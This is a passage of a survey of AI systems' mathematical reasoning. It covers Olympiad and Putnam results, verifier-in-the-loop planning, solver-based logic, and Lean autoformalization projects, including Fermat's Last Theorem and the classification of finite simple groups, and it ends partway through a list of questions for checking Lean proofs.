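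The checking took a lot of computation. The whole run produced about 2.3 billion tokens and used 4,800 hours of processor time on NVIDIA GB200 chips. After the contest deadline, the search found a better proof for Problem 6, but the panel rejected that one too. Independent mathematicians gave it 4 of 7 points.

### English and Lean in competition

Systems that write proofs in Lean avoid the grading problem, but in 2025 they solved fewer problems than models writing informal proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues compared the two approaches on PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems with formal statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct informal proofs for nearly 83% of the problems tested, while Goedel-Prover-V2, the best openly available formal prover, solved under 19%.

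The real gap was probably smaller. The informal figure covers a subset of 114 problems, while the formal one covers the full benchmark. When a problem asked for a final answer, the researchers gave it to the informal models because the formal statements include it. Seed-Prover, a private Lean system, had already reached 50% with a more elaborate search, which the informal models did not use.

Informal and formal approaches performed more similarly at the 2025 IMO. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of six problems in English within the contestants' 4.5-hour limit, earning 35 points. The year before, its systems needed two to three days, and experts translated the problems into formal languages by hand. OpenAI's model also earned 35 points with English proofs, but Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that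 only Google had officially entered and that OpenAI evaluated its own model.

The Lean system Seed Prover earned 30 certified points, a silver-medal score, after three days. ByteDance Seed (2025) reports that the system solved the first five problems after a longer search. The start-up Harmonic posted Lean proofs for five of the six problems, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. Given enough time, the formal systems solved as many problems as the informal ones.

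People had to read the English proofs to check them. The IMO's president described Google's solutions as clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. A contest official explains in *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* that a clean, standard proof is quick to mark, but that graders have to work through a messy one and agree on how many points to deduct for each gap. The official also says that OpenAI wrote its solutions in a strange style, and that a hint in an unpublished prompt could make a problem much easier.

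These results came from unreleased systems. Publicly available models scored below 40% on the same problems, according to *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions.

A year later, several AI systems reportedly earned perfect scores at the Olympiad, which left little room to measure further progress. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Chinese social media company RedNote entered a language model called dots-note-3.0, which scored 42 out of 42, the first perfect score by an AI model. Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned one, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The same report says an investor, Deedy Das, gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot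 AI and Axiom Math and reported 42 points for all four.

Formal provers had caught up on the Putnam by then. In *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, Zhao (2026) told other Lean users that AxiomProver, a team of AI agents that writes Lean, had solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of the December 2025 contest and the other four within days. Anyone with Lean could recheck all twelve proofs, whereas RedNote's perfect score depended on the judgment of the IMO's graders.

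## Handing steps to external solvers and verifiers

Some kinds of reasoning, such as planning, are much easier for a program to check than mathematical proofs. A planning problem has a starting situation, a goal, and a set of actions, each with conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. A plan is a list of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Researchers usually write these problems in a language called PDDL, and a program called VAL can then check a plan and report any action whose conditions don't hold. Planning has therefore become a main testing ground for systems in which a language model proposes solutions and another program checks them.

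### Propose, test, try again

Kambhampati and colleagues named their 2024 design for such systems LLM-Modulo. It works as a loop:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. The system converts the plan into whatever format each critic needs. A language model can do this too.
3. The critics test the plan. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether each action is possible or the trip fits the budget. Soft critics judge style or the user's preferences, and may themselves be language models.
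4. If a critic objects, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model proposes another plan.
5. The loop ends when the critics accept the plan. At a minimum, every hard critic has to accept it.

An objection can be as brief as "try again". It can also identify one error, list every error, or suggest a replacement for part of the plan.

For example, suppose block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In the first round, the model proposes:

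1. Pick up B.
2. Put B on C.
3. Pick up A.
4. Put A on B.

The verifier accepts the first two actions but rejects the third, because C is still on top of A. The controller adds this objection to the prompt, and in the second round the model proposes:

1. Lift C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Put B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Put A on B.

Every action is now possible and the tower is the right one, so the verifier accepts the plan.

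If the hard critics are sound, the loop never returns an invalid plan, however poor the model is. But it may never return a plan, because the model may never propose a valid one. The guarantee also holds only if the critics' rules describe the world correctly. If B is glued to the table and the rules don't mention it, the verifier will accept a plan that fails. Kambhampati and colleagues want human experts to review these rules once for each type of problem and then stay out of the loop. People who keep prompting a model until its plan works may be doing the planning themselves.

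They concede that a conventional planner can use orders of magnitude less computation when it can handle the problem. LLM-Modulo is meant for less precisely specified tasks, such as travel requests in ordinary language. On one travel benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded only 0.7% of the time with the best prompting methods. Adding automated critics raised that rate about sixfold within ten rounds, but most requests still went unmet.

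### Planning before reasoning models

The case for LLM-Modulo rested largely on experiments by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4 on stacking three to five blocks (Blocksworld), delivering packages by truck and airplane (Logistics), and a disguised version of Blocksworld in which, for example, "pick up" became "attack". They then let GPT-4 retry 50 problems of each type that it had failed, with up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL on its errors.

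| Problem type | GPT-4 alone, all problems | GPT-4 with VAL, 50 failed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34% | 82% |
| Logistics | 14% | 70% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 10% |

The two columns cover different sets of problems, although later accounts sometimes present 82% as GPT-4's overall score with feedback. If the 50 problems were typical of its failures, GPT-4 with VAL would have solved about 88% of all the Blocksworld problems. That fits the later results of Stechly and colleagues, in which much of the improvement came simply from more attempts and a reliable way to recognize a good one.

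GPT-4's faulty plans were also useful as drafts. A planner called LPG, which repairs a plan until it works, needed an average of 8.9 search steps starting from GPT-4's Blocksworld plans and 15.8 starting from nothing. With the disguised names, GPT-4's drafts didn't help. The researchers took the names' effect as evidence that GPT-4 matched patterns from its training rather than reasoning about the rules. By comparison, 39 of 50 people (78%) solved a Blocksworld problem with the ordinary names.

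### Reasoning models on planning tests

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, the same research group tested it without tools. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. With random strings as names, it still solved 37.3%, whereas earlier models had solved essentially none.

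The performance of o1-preview fell quickly on larger problems. It solved only 23.6% of 110 problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. Of 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognized 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan, necessarily wrong, for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all the standard problems in about a tenth of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds or more.

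The strongest evidence on newer models comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since updated with models from 2026. They generated 360 new problems of eight types from an international planning competition. These were far harder than the earlier problems, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and VAL checked their finished plans. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem.

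| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Random names don't affect the planners, which use only the structure of a problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved just 14 fewer problems with random names. In its chain of thought, it often recognized four of the eight problem types from their structure, so similar problems in its training may have helped. But it never identified the other four types and solved only seven fewer problems on those, so familiarity can't explain most of its success.

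Models did best on problems with repetitive actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems of one type, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. Of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps, which is further evidence that reasoning models can carry out very long procedures.

The claim that language models can't produce valid plans on their own is no longer tenable, although *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) still describes their planning abilities as "contested". Kambhampati's group had moved some way from that claim by 2024, when it described models like o1 as much better but still fallible sources of plans.

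The group's other claim, that a model's plans need an outside check, has held up better. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems. When a conventional planner fails, it normally returns nothing, while a model may return an invalid plan that looks valid, as o1-preview did when the goal was impossible. Corrêa and colleagues also note that the planners usually finish within seconds on one processor core and that the models use orders of magnitude more energy. Their tests accepted any valid plan, but conventional planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

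### Translating a problem for a solver

In LLM-Modulo, the model searches for an answer and a program checks it. In the *translate-and-solve* design, the model only translates the problem into a formal language, and a solver finds the answer. Logic-LM and LINC, both from 2023, use this design with logical formulas. Program-aided reasoning applies the same idea to calculation, with the model writing a short program and an interpreter running it.

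A problem from Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, shows the benefit. Alice scored higher than Bob, Charlie scored lower than Alice, and Diana scored higher than Charlie. Who scored higher, Bob or Diana? In their example, reasoning in prose wrongly concludes that Diana did. A translation gives the solver three constraints, using each person's initial for their score:

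a > b, c < a, d > c

To test whether Diana must have beaten Bob, the solver adds the opposite, b ≥ d, and searches for scores that satisfy all the constraints. If there were none, Diana must have beaten Bob. But a = 4, b = 3, d = 2 and c = 1 works, so she didn't necessarily beat him. The same method shows that Bob didn't necessarily beat Diana either, so the question has no definite answer.

Now suppose the model gets one sign wrong and writes c > a. Then d > c > a > b, and the solver proves that Diana beat Bob. The proof is valid, but it is for a different problem from the one the model was given. Many systems send a solver's error messages back to the model so that it can repair its translation, but that wouldn't help here because the faulty version runs without an error.

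A translation can also go wrong by leaving something out. People solving a seating puzzle assume that two guests can't share a chair, but a solver will allow it unless a constraint rules it out. The model must also choose a suitable solver, since some are better at arithmetic and others at general logic.

Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolLKG*, compared Logic-LM and ordinary chain of thought with their own system, which picks a solver for each problem:

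| Test | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | SymbolLKG |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (logic puzzles written by people) | 70.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | 35.1% | 43.0% | 57.9% |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering objects) | 75.3% | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| ProofWriter (chains of rules) | 68.1% | 79.7% | 73.6% |
| ProntoQA (simple chains of rules) | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% |

The solvers helped most where the puzzle required a search through many combinations. On ProntoQA, where chain of thought was already almost perfect, Logic-LM scored more than 15 points lower. The solver doesn't make invalid deductions, so the most likely cause is faulty translation. The comparison with SymbolLKG is less clear, because SymbolLKG ran on Llama 3.3 70B and Fan and colleagues describe the chain-of-thought baseline only as a strong proprietary model.

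Solvers help reasoning models less on tests like these. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, tested methods based on Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on logic problems called ProverQA. LogicAgent, which hands deductions to a solver, was slightly more accurate than a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to reason alone, but it generated about 12,600 tokens per answer, compared with 1,200 for the trained model. In *SokoBench* (2026), reasoning models wrote box-pushing puzzles in the planning language PDDL and called a planner to solve them, which took considerably longer than reasoning alone.

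Another objection to translate-and-solve, from Kambhampati and colleagues, is that it wastes what models know by using them as "glorified translators" and limits the system to problems the solver can express and solve in reasonable time. In their design, the program only has to check whether an answer is good, which is usually easier than finding one.

### Moving the checker into training

A program can also check a model's work during training, as with DeepSeek-R1. Kambhampati and colleagues, in their later paper on intermediate tokens, describe this as a version of LLM-Modulo in which the checking happens during training instead of use. They connect it with a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence consists of shifting the test into the generator.

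While R1's training checked only final answers, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, part of the company's 2024 Olympiad entry, used Lean to check whole proofs. A language model translated a large collection of problems into millions of formal statements, which AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove. A network suggested the next tactics, a search program explored the promising ones, and Lean determined which were valid and what remained to be proved. Training on each completed proof made the network better at choosing tactics.

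Mistranslation does less harm in this kind of training. Lean checks only the formal statement, so one that doesn't match the original problem is still a usable exercise. For the hardest contest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants of each problem and trained on them before solving the original. AlphaProof used Lean throughout, so its results don't show what the network could do alone.

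Cao and colleagues also trained models to use a checker as they reasoned, alternating between a step in prose, a short program that tests the step, and the result of running the program. A larger model wrote the training examples, and the researchers ran every program and discarded those whose results didn't fit. In a second stage, they rewarded correct final answers and well-formed responses. The program results therefore guided the model as it worked but did not directly set its reward.

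The 7-billion-parameter model trained with formal checks averaged 51.9% on six tests of logic, mathematics and general knowledge. A model trained on the same problems without formal checks averaged 37.0%. That comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because the developer's standard version of the same model scored 43.7% without any of this training. SimpleTIR, a rival that uses programs mainly for calculation, averaged 49.4% but did much better on a hard mathematics contest (41.0% against 20.8%).

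Requiring a formal check after every step made the model worse at mathematics. Instead of adding numbers directly, it guessed the sums and used a solver to check them. The researchers fixed this by letting the model calculate freely and reserving formal checks for logical steps.

### Do the gains last without the checker?

Zhang, Mao and colleagues tested this more directly with a training method called PROOF-R1. The model writes a proof as a list of steps, and for each step it gives the conclusion, the earlier statements it depends on, and the rule of logic that connects them. A solver then checks whether the conclusion follows by adding the conclusion's negation to those statements and looking for a contradiction.

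Suppose all managers and all engineers have access to a building, and Alex is an engineer but not a manager. A model might conclude that Alex has no access because Alex isn't a manager. This doesn't follow, so the step earns 0.1. A step that concludes Alex has access because Alex is an engineer earns the full 1.0, or 0.3 if it names the wrong rule. A step in an unreadable format earns nothing. Later steps can rely only on conclusions that have passed the check, and only steps that the final answer depends on share the reward for a correct answer.

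After training, the model answers in one pass without a solver, and the researchers use the solver only to score the result. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B on two tests that it hadn't trained on:

| Test | Model | Correct answers | Valid steps | Valid steps with the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Before training | 88.9% | 64.5% | 38.9% |
| FOLIO | PROOF-R1 | 90.9% | 82.6% | 59.7% |
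| ProofWriter | Before training | 80.9% | 77.1% | 51.8% |
| ProofWriter | PROOF-R1 | 94.9% | 97.6% | 85.5% |

The improvement therefore persisted without the checker. Training the same model to imitate verified proofs did not raise its share of valid steps on either test, which suggests that feedback on its own steps made the difference. The model also wrote no more text than before. Rechecking the proofs of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, with three other checking programs gave identical scores, which indicates that the improvement did not come merely from exploiting a quirk of the solver used in training.

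The gains for Qwen2.5-7B were less impressive. On ProverQA, its share of valid steps rose only from 67.6% to 70.2%, while the share that were valid and had the right rule rose from 18.9% to 41.2%. The model mainly learned to justify its steps properly, and about 30% were still invalid.

Even Qwen3-8B's best results don't guarantee valid proofs. After training, 96.6% of its steps on ProverQA were valid, so if errors were independent, about 30% of ten-step proofs would contain at least one invalid step. The problems also came with their premises already in logical notation, so PROOF-R1 avoided the translation errors that affect Logic-LM and similar systems. Zhang, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that such tests leave out much of the ambiguity and unstated background knowledge in ordinary language.

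### Is a model with a checker one system?

A model that decides what to check, writes the check, runs it and changes its reasoning in response could reasonably count as one integrated system. Cao and colleagues provide some support for this view, because their model had to learn when and how to use formal checks. When they skipped the training examples and relied on rewards alone, its average score was 42.7% instead of 51.9%. The solver was available in both cases, so the difference came from the model's skill in using it.

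The opposing argument is that the guarantee still comes from the tool. Kambhampati and colleagues describe the soundness of LLM-Modulo as "inherited" from its hard critics. With a weaker model generating plans, the loop finds fewer valid ones but still accepts no invalid ones. The guarantee is lost if a language model replaces the plan validator VAL, even if that model is usually right.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different questions. Testing the model and its tools together makes sense for predicting how many problems the system will solve. But a user deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs to know which part of the system checked it and exactly what the check covered.

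This matters most when the model writes its own check. In LLM-Modulo, experts can review the rules before the model proposes anything. In Cao and colleagues' system, the model chooses the formula, so the solver may confirm a formula that is trivial or doesn't match the prose. They say their method provides "step-level correctness guarantees", but the guarantees cover only the formulas. They also found that solvers disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains with correct answers, but some of those steps may have been correct in prose but mistranslated into formulas.

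A system can reduce this risk by showing the formulas with its answer, so that a reader can compare them with the original question and rerun the solver. In the problem about Bob and Diana, the reader would have three short inequalities to compare.

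## Translating informal arguments into machine-checked proofs

The problem about Bob and Diana needed only three formal statements. A mathematical theorem can need thousands, and someone has to choose them as well as prove them. Autoformalization of a whole proof usually goes through these stages:

1. State the theorem in the formal language.
2. Break the informal proof into a chain of smaller claims, called lemmas, and state each one formally.
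3. Prove each lemma.
4. Run the checker and read its error messages.
5. Repair the faulty proofs. If a lemma is false or doesn't help, change the plan.

Draft, Sketch, and Prove (2022), an early system, followed much of this pattern. A language model drafted an informal proof, an autoformalizer translated the draft into a formal sketch, and a separate prover completed the proof (Liang, Song and colleagues, *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving*, 2025).

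### One sentence of prose in Lean

A problem from a 2002 American contest concerns three consecutive positive integers whose product is eight times their sum. If the first is a, then a(a + 1)(a + 2) = 24(a + 1). A prose solution might continue, "Cancelling a + 1 gives a(a + 2) = 24, so a = 4." Here is a Lean sketch of that one sentence:

```lean
theorem first_number (a : ℤ) (ha : 0 < a)
    (h : a * (a + 1) * (a + 2) = 24 * (a + 1)) : a = 4 := by
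  have h1 : a + 1 ≠ 0 := sorry
  have h2 : a * (a + 2) = 24 := sorry
  have h3 : (a - 4) * (a + 6) = 0 := sorry
  have h4 : a + 6 ≠ 0 := sorry
  have h5 : a - 4 = 0 := sorry
  omega
```

Each `have` line states a lemma, and `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The last line derives the conclusion from `h5` using `omega`, a tactic that proves simple facts about whole numbers. Lean accepts the sketch with a warning, so a model can confirm that the lemmas imply the theorem before it proves any of them.

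The prose mentions only `h2`. Cancelling a + 1 is valid because a + 1 isn't zero (`h1`). Moving 24 to the left and factoring gives `h3`, so one of the two factors must be zero. It can't be a + 6, because a is positive (`h4`), which leaves a − 4 (`h5`).

`omega` can also prove `h1` and `h4`. It fails on `h3`, which involves a multiplied by itself, and Lean reports an error. The model can repair this by switching to a tactic for algebra. But if it had left out the assumption `ha`, that a is positive, the theorem would be false, because −6 also satisfies the equation. No change to the proof would work, and the model would have to correct the statement.

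### Separate models for planning and proving

In 2025, Liang and colleagues argued that one model should plan a proof and another should fill in the details. Their starting point was that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved over 80% of PutnamBench problems with prose proofs, while the formal prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved under 8%.

Developers train formal provers by rewarding a model only when its complete Lean proof passes the checker. Liang and colleagues argue that this teaches the model to avoid ambitious plans and to break problems into trivial pieces that automatic tactics can settle.

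Their example is a proof of the 2002 contest problem by Kimina-Prover, another formal prover. The proof shows that a is at most 6 and has Lean try every remaining value, rather than cancelling a + 1. This is valid, and reasonable for only six values, but the same approach can't solve a problem with infinitely many possibilities. One example also can't establish that the training caused the habit.

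Their own system worked in three stages. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the formal theorem, devised a strategy and wrote formal statements of useful lemmas, without proofs. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 then tried to prove each lemma up to 128 times, and the system discarded any lemma it couldn't prove. In the last stage, a model used the remaining lemmas to prove the theorem.

Problem 1 of the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad shows what such a plan looks like. It asks for every function f from integers to integers that satisfies f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. Gemini proposed this chain:

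- f(f(x)) = 2f(x) + f(0), which comes from setting a to 0.
- f(2x) = 2f(x) − f(0), which comes from setting b to 0 and using the first lemma.
- f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) − f(0), which combines the first two.
- f(x) = cx + f(0) for some integer c.
- c is 0 or 2.

Only two kinds of function remain: the one that is always 0, and 2x plus any constant. Substitution confirms that both work.

The system solved five of the non-geometry problems from the 2000 to 2024 Olympiads. That is a small share, but Liang and colleagues knew of no earlier open-source prover that had solved any of them.

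The plan to use a specialized prover throughout failed, however, because the small prover tended to ignore the finished lemmas and start again from scratch. Liang and colleagues therefore had two general-purpose models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write the final Lean proofs, which already made the division between a model that reasons and a model that writes Lean less clear.

In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that many formal benchmarks make the task easier by including the answer in the theorem statement. Their system first has a general model find the answer in prose and check it, then passes the completed statement to a formal prover. It proved 36 PutnamBench theorems. They report that leading models find the right answer to over 80% of problems on which formal provers succeed less than 10% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty of translation,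 because a model can find the right answer without having a valid proof to translate.

### Which part of the translation fails?

To prove a formal statement in Lean, a model has to work out the argument, know what Mathlib contains, and write correct code. ProofGrid removed the need for a library, but many models still made mistakes in the notation. Two benchmarks from 2026 test models in Lean itself, both on mathematical analysis, the study of limits, continuity and integrals.

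*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 undergraduate theorems and 100 from doctoral qualifying exams. Human experts wrote the formal statements, and three others reviewed each one, so the models only had to supply proofs. With eight attempts per theorem, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved 16% of the undergraduate theorems and 5% of the doctoral ones.

The researchers also asked three models for informal proofs of the same theorems. These are the numbers of theorems proved at each level, out of 100:

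| Model | Undergraduate, prose | Undergraduate, Lean | Doctoral, prose | Doctoral, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

The models had one attempt at each informal proof and 32 at each Lean proof. GPT-5.5 graded the informal proofs, and model graders can accept flawed proofs. But the difference would disappear only if GPT-5.5 was wrong about nearly every proof it accepted from GLM-5.1.

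Pu and colleagues examined failed Lean proofs from three models: DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The most common problems were errors in using Mathlib and unfinished proofs. The models often cited nonexistent theorems with names that fit Mathlib's naming conventions. Other errors came from confusing the real numbers with Mathlib's type for nonnegative numbers that may be infinite. Lean syntax errors were the least common overall.

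These results suggest that unfamiliarity with Mathlib is a major obstacle, but unfinished proofs are harder to interpret. A model may leave a `sorry` because it can't find the right theorem, or because its informal argument lacked the hardest step. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 80 of its sampled doctoral-level proofs unfinished.

Training on Lean proofs helps models write them. Nemotron-3-Nano, a small model trained on many Lean proofs, proved 3.6% of the undergraduate theorems within eight attempts. GLM-5.1 proved 0.4%, although its informal proofs were excellent.

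*ProofGap* tests much smaller pieces of work. Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *ProofGap*, divided the solutions to 3,015 textbook exercises into 26,116 individual steps. For each step, the model receives the facts established so far and the next claim, all in Lean, and has to prove that claim. The researchers also tested whether models could prove the complete exercises. These are the results for a sample of 280 steps and the 280 exercises they came from, with eight attempts at each:

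| Model | Single steps | Whole exercises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.0% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 39.6% | 5.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 39.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 35.7% | 4.3% |

The last three models are specialized provers. All the general models beat them on single steps, though the specialized provers are also small.

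Compounding errors explain much of the drop from steps to exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 79% of the steps on a single attempt. The median exercise in the full collection has seven steps, so if each step succeeded independently at that rate, the model would prove about 20% of the exercises. It proved 13% on a single attempt. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same calculation gives 17%, and the actual figure was 8%.

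This estimate is rough because the exercises vary in length and some steps are much harder than others. Still, two other differences probably contributed to the shortfall. A model working on a whole exercise has to find the intermediate claims itself, and each attempt was limited to 8,192 tokens, however long the exercise was.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that ProofGap doesn't test translation from prose, because its claims are already in Lean. It measures whether a model can justify one step using Lean and its library. By mid-2026 the leading models usually could. Even GLM-5.2, which is closely related to the model that failed almost completely on MA-ProofBench, proved about two-thirds of the steps. Trouble with Lean's syntax therefore probably doesn't explain the MA-ProofBench failure, although the two tests used different versions of GLM and different problems.

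In both benchmarks, the models made several separate attempts instead of correcting one proof in response to Lean's errors. The researchers also supplied the formal theorem statements. The scores for whole theorems and exercises therefore cover only the second and third stages of the pipeline, and the single-step scores cover only the third.

### From textbooks to Fermat's Last Theorem

An AI agent, a model that uses tools in a loop, can run Lean, read the errors and try again. Teams of agents have now formalized mathematics far beyond what these benchmarks test.

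Hales traces the change from September 2025, when the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem. He calls this a "quasi-autoformalization" because people had to guide the AI whenever it got stuck. In January 2026, Josef Urban reported the autoformalization of large parts of James Munkres's standard topology textbook, which produced 130,000 lines in two weeks. In May, a group at Meta did the same for a large part of 26 textbooks. People had written all the definitions, theorems and proofs in these books, so the AI's task was to express them formally.

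In March, Math Inc. formalized the solution to the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, about a week after announcing a complete formal proof for eight dimensions. The AI followed a published proof by Maryna Viazovska and her collaborators. Hales does not call this one "quasi", which suggests that it needed less guidance. The formal proof was about 500,000 lines long, similar to the human-written formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Later pruning cut it to about 200,000, so line count is a poor measure of how much mathematics a formal proof contains.

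The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September was much larger. The theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof depends on several other deep theorems, which the agents had to prove in the cases they needed. Anthropic reports that the final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

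Claude's first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress but lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that stores theorems in a graph of their dependencies. An agent can state the lemmas it needs and use them in a proof while other agents work on proving them. This extends the `sorry` sketch to thousands of lemmas. The platform also stores a plain-language description of every theorem so that agents can find and reuse earlier work.

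The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* shows the agents repairing their plans. Agents usually checked whether a lemma was true before others tried to prove it. On the ninth day they found a false one, corrected it, and completed that whole branch of the proof in less than three hours. On the eleventh day a reviewing agent approved another false lemma, but a different agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about.

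People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other Lean or mathematics during the run. They occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a supporting theorem soon. But the agents depended heavily on earlier human work. They followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument, used Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from two existing formalization projects.

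One of those projects belongs to Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to formalize the theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalization can now do. Mathematicians already accepted the theorem, so the achievement was translating its proof into a form a computer can check.

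### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote its original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

A team led from Tsinghua University began formalizing parts of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in January 2026. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes how the team's system searched the literature, translated it and constructed proofs. The system stopped and referred doubtful cases to a person. By August it had written 994,000 lines of code and proved four major theorems leading toward the classification. One was the Feit–Thompson theorem, which an earlier team of 15 people had taken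 six years to formalize.

Axiom Math then formalized the whole classification in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the length as 43.1 million lines of Lean. People were more closely involved than in the Fermat project. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents and gave them an initial plan of the proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors.

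The work also found errors in the published proofs. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 required a notable departure from the published argument. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong.

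A faithful translation of that proof would have failed in Lean, so the project needed a different argument. This change of plan, the fifth stage of the pipeline, required original mathematics, including a new result in group theory. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, worked with Axiom on the repair.

In November, Axiom released a formal version of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry with about 7,500 pages. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* explains that new proofs in this field often depend on long chains of earlier theorems that nobody had yet written in Lean. The new library, which has about 16 million lines, supplies these theorems for people and AI agents to reuse. Missing library material is becoming less of an obstacle because agents can now write it themselves.

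The results still need work before everyone can use them. Anthropic notes that the Fermat proof is not yet ready to be added to Mathlib.

### Is translation still a separate layer?

Draft, Sketch, and Prove put a separate translation component between the model that drafted a proof and the program that completed it. Leading systems no longer need a separate component for translation. Anthropic describes the model behind the Fermat proof as a general-purpose research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Copies of it planned the proof, stated the lemmas, proved them in Lean and reviewed one another's work.

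A model can start translating before the informal proof is finished. Anthropic reports that Claude often writes Lean while looking for a new result, and seems to use the partial proofs to test its ideas. An error message from Lean can then lead it to revise the informal argument.

But translation remains a distinct skill, even when the same model does both the reasoning and the translation. GLM-5.1 could explain the proofs of most theorems in MA-ProofBench but could express almost none of them in Lean. Translation also still takes a lot of computation. The Fermat project used about six billion output tokens to formalize a theorem whose proof had been in print for three decades, and it succeeded only after people improved how the agents were organized. These projects show what models can do with Lean, a library and a shared plan, but they are weak evidence of how well the same models would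 write formal proofs unaided.

However well a system proves theorems, it still has to state them correctly. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes autoformalization as a task of specification, because a formal statement can be provable without being faithful to the original. In the Fermat project, a mistranslated lemma would have done little harm if it was true and still helped to prove the final theorem. But in a library such as the Stacks Project, every statement has to be faithful because other people will rely on it.

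## What a machine-checked proof does and does not guarantee

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who is formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem by hand, suggests four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed an AI-written proof. He sets them out on his blog, in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
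3. Does the code prove that statement?
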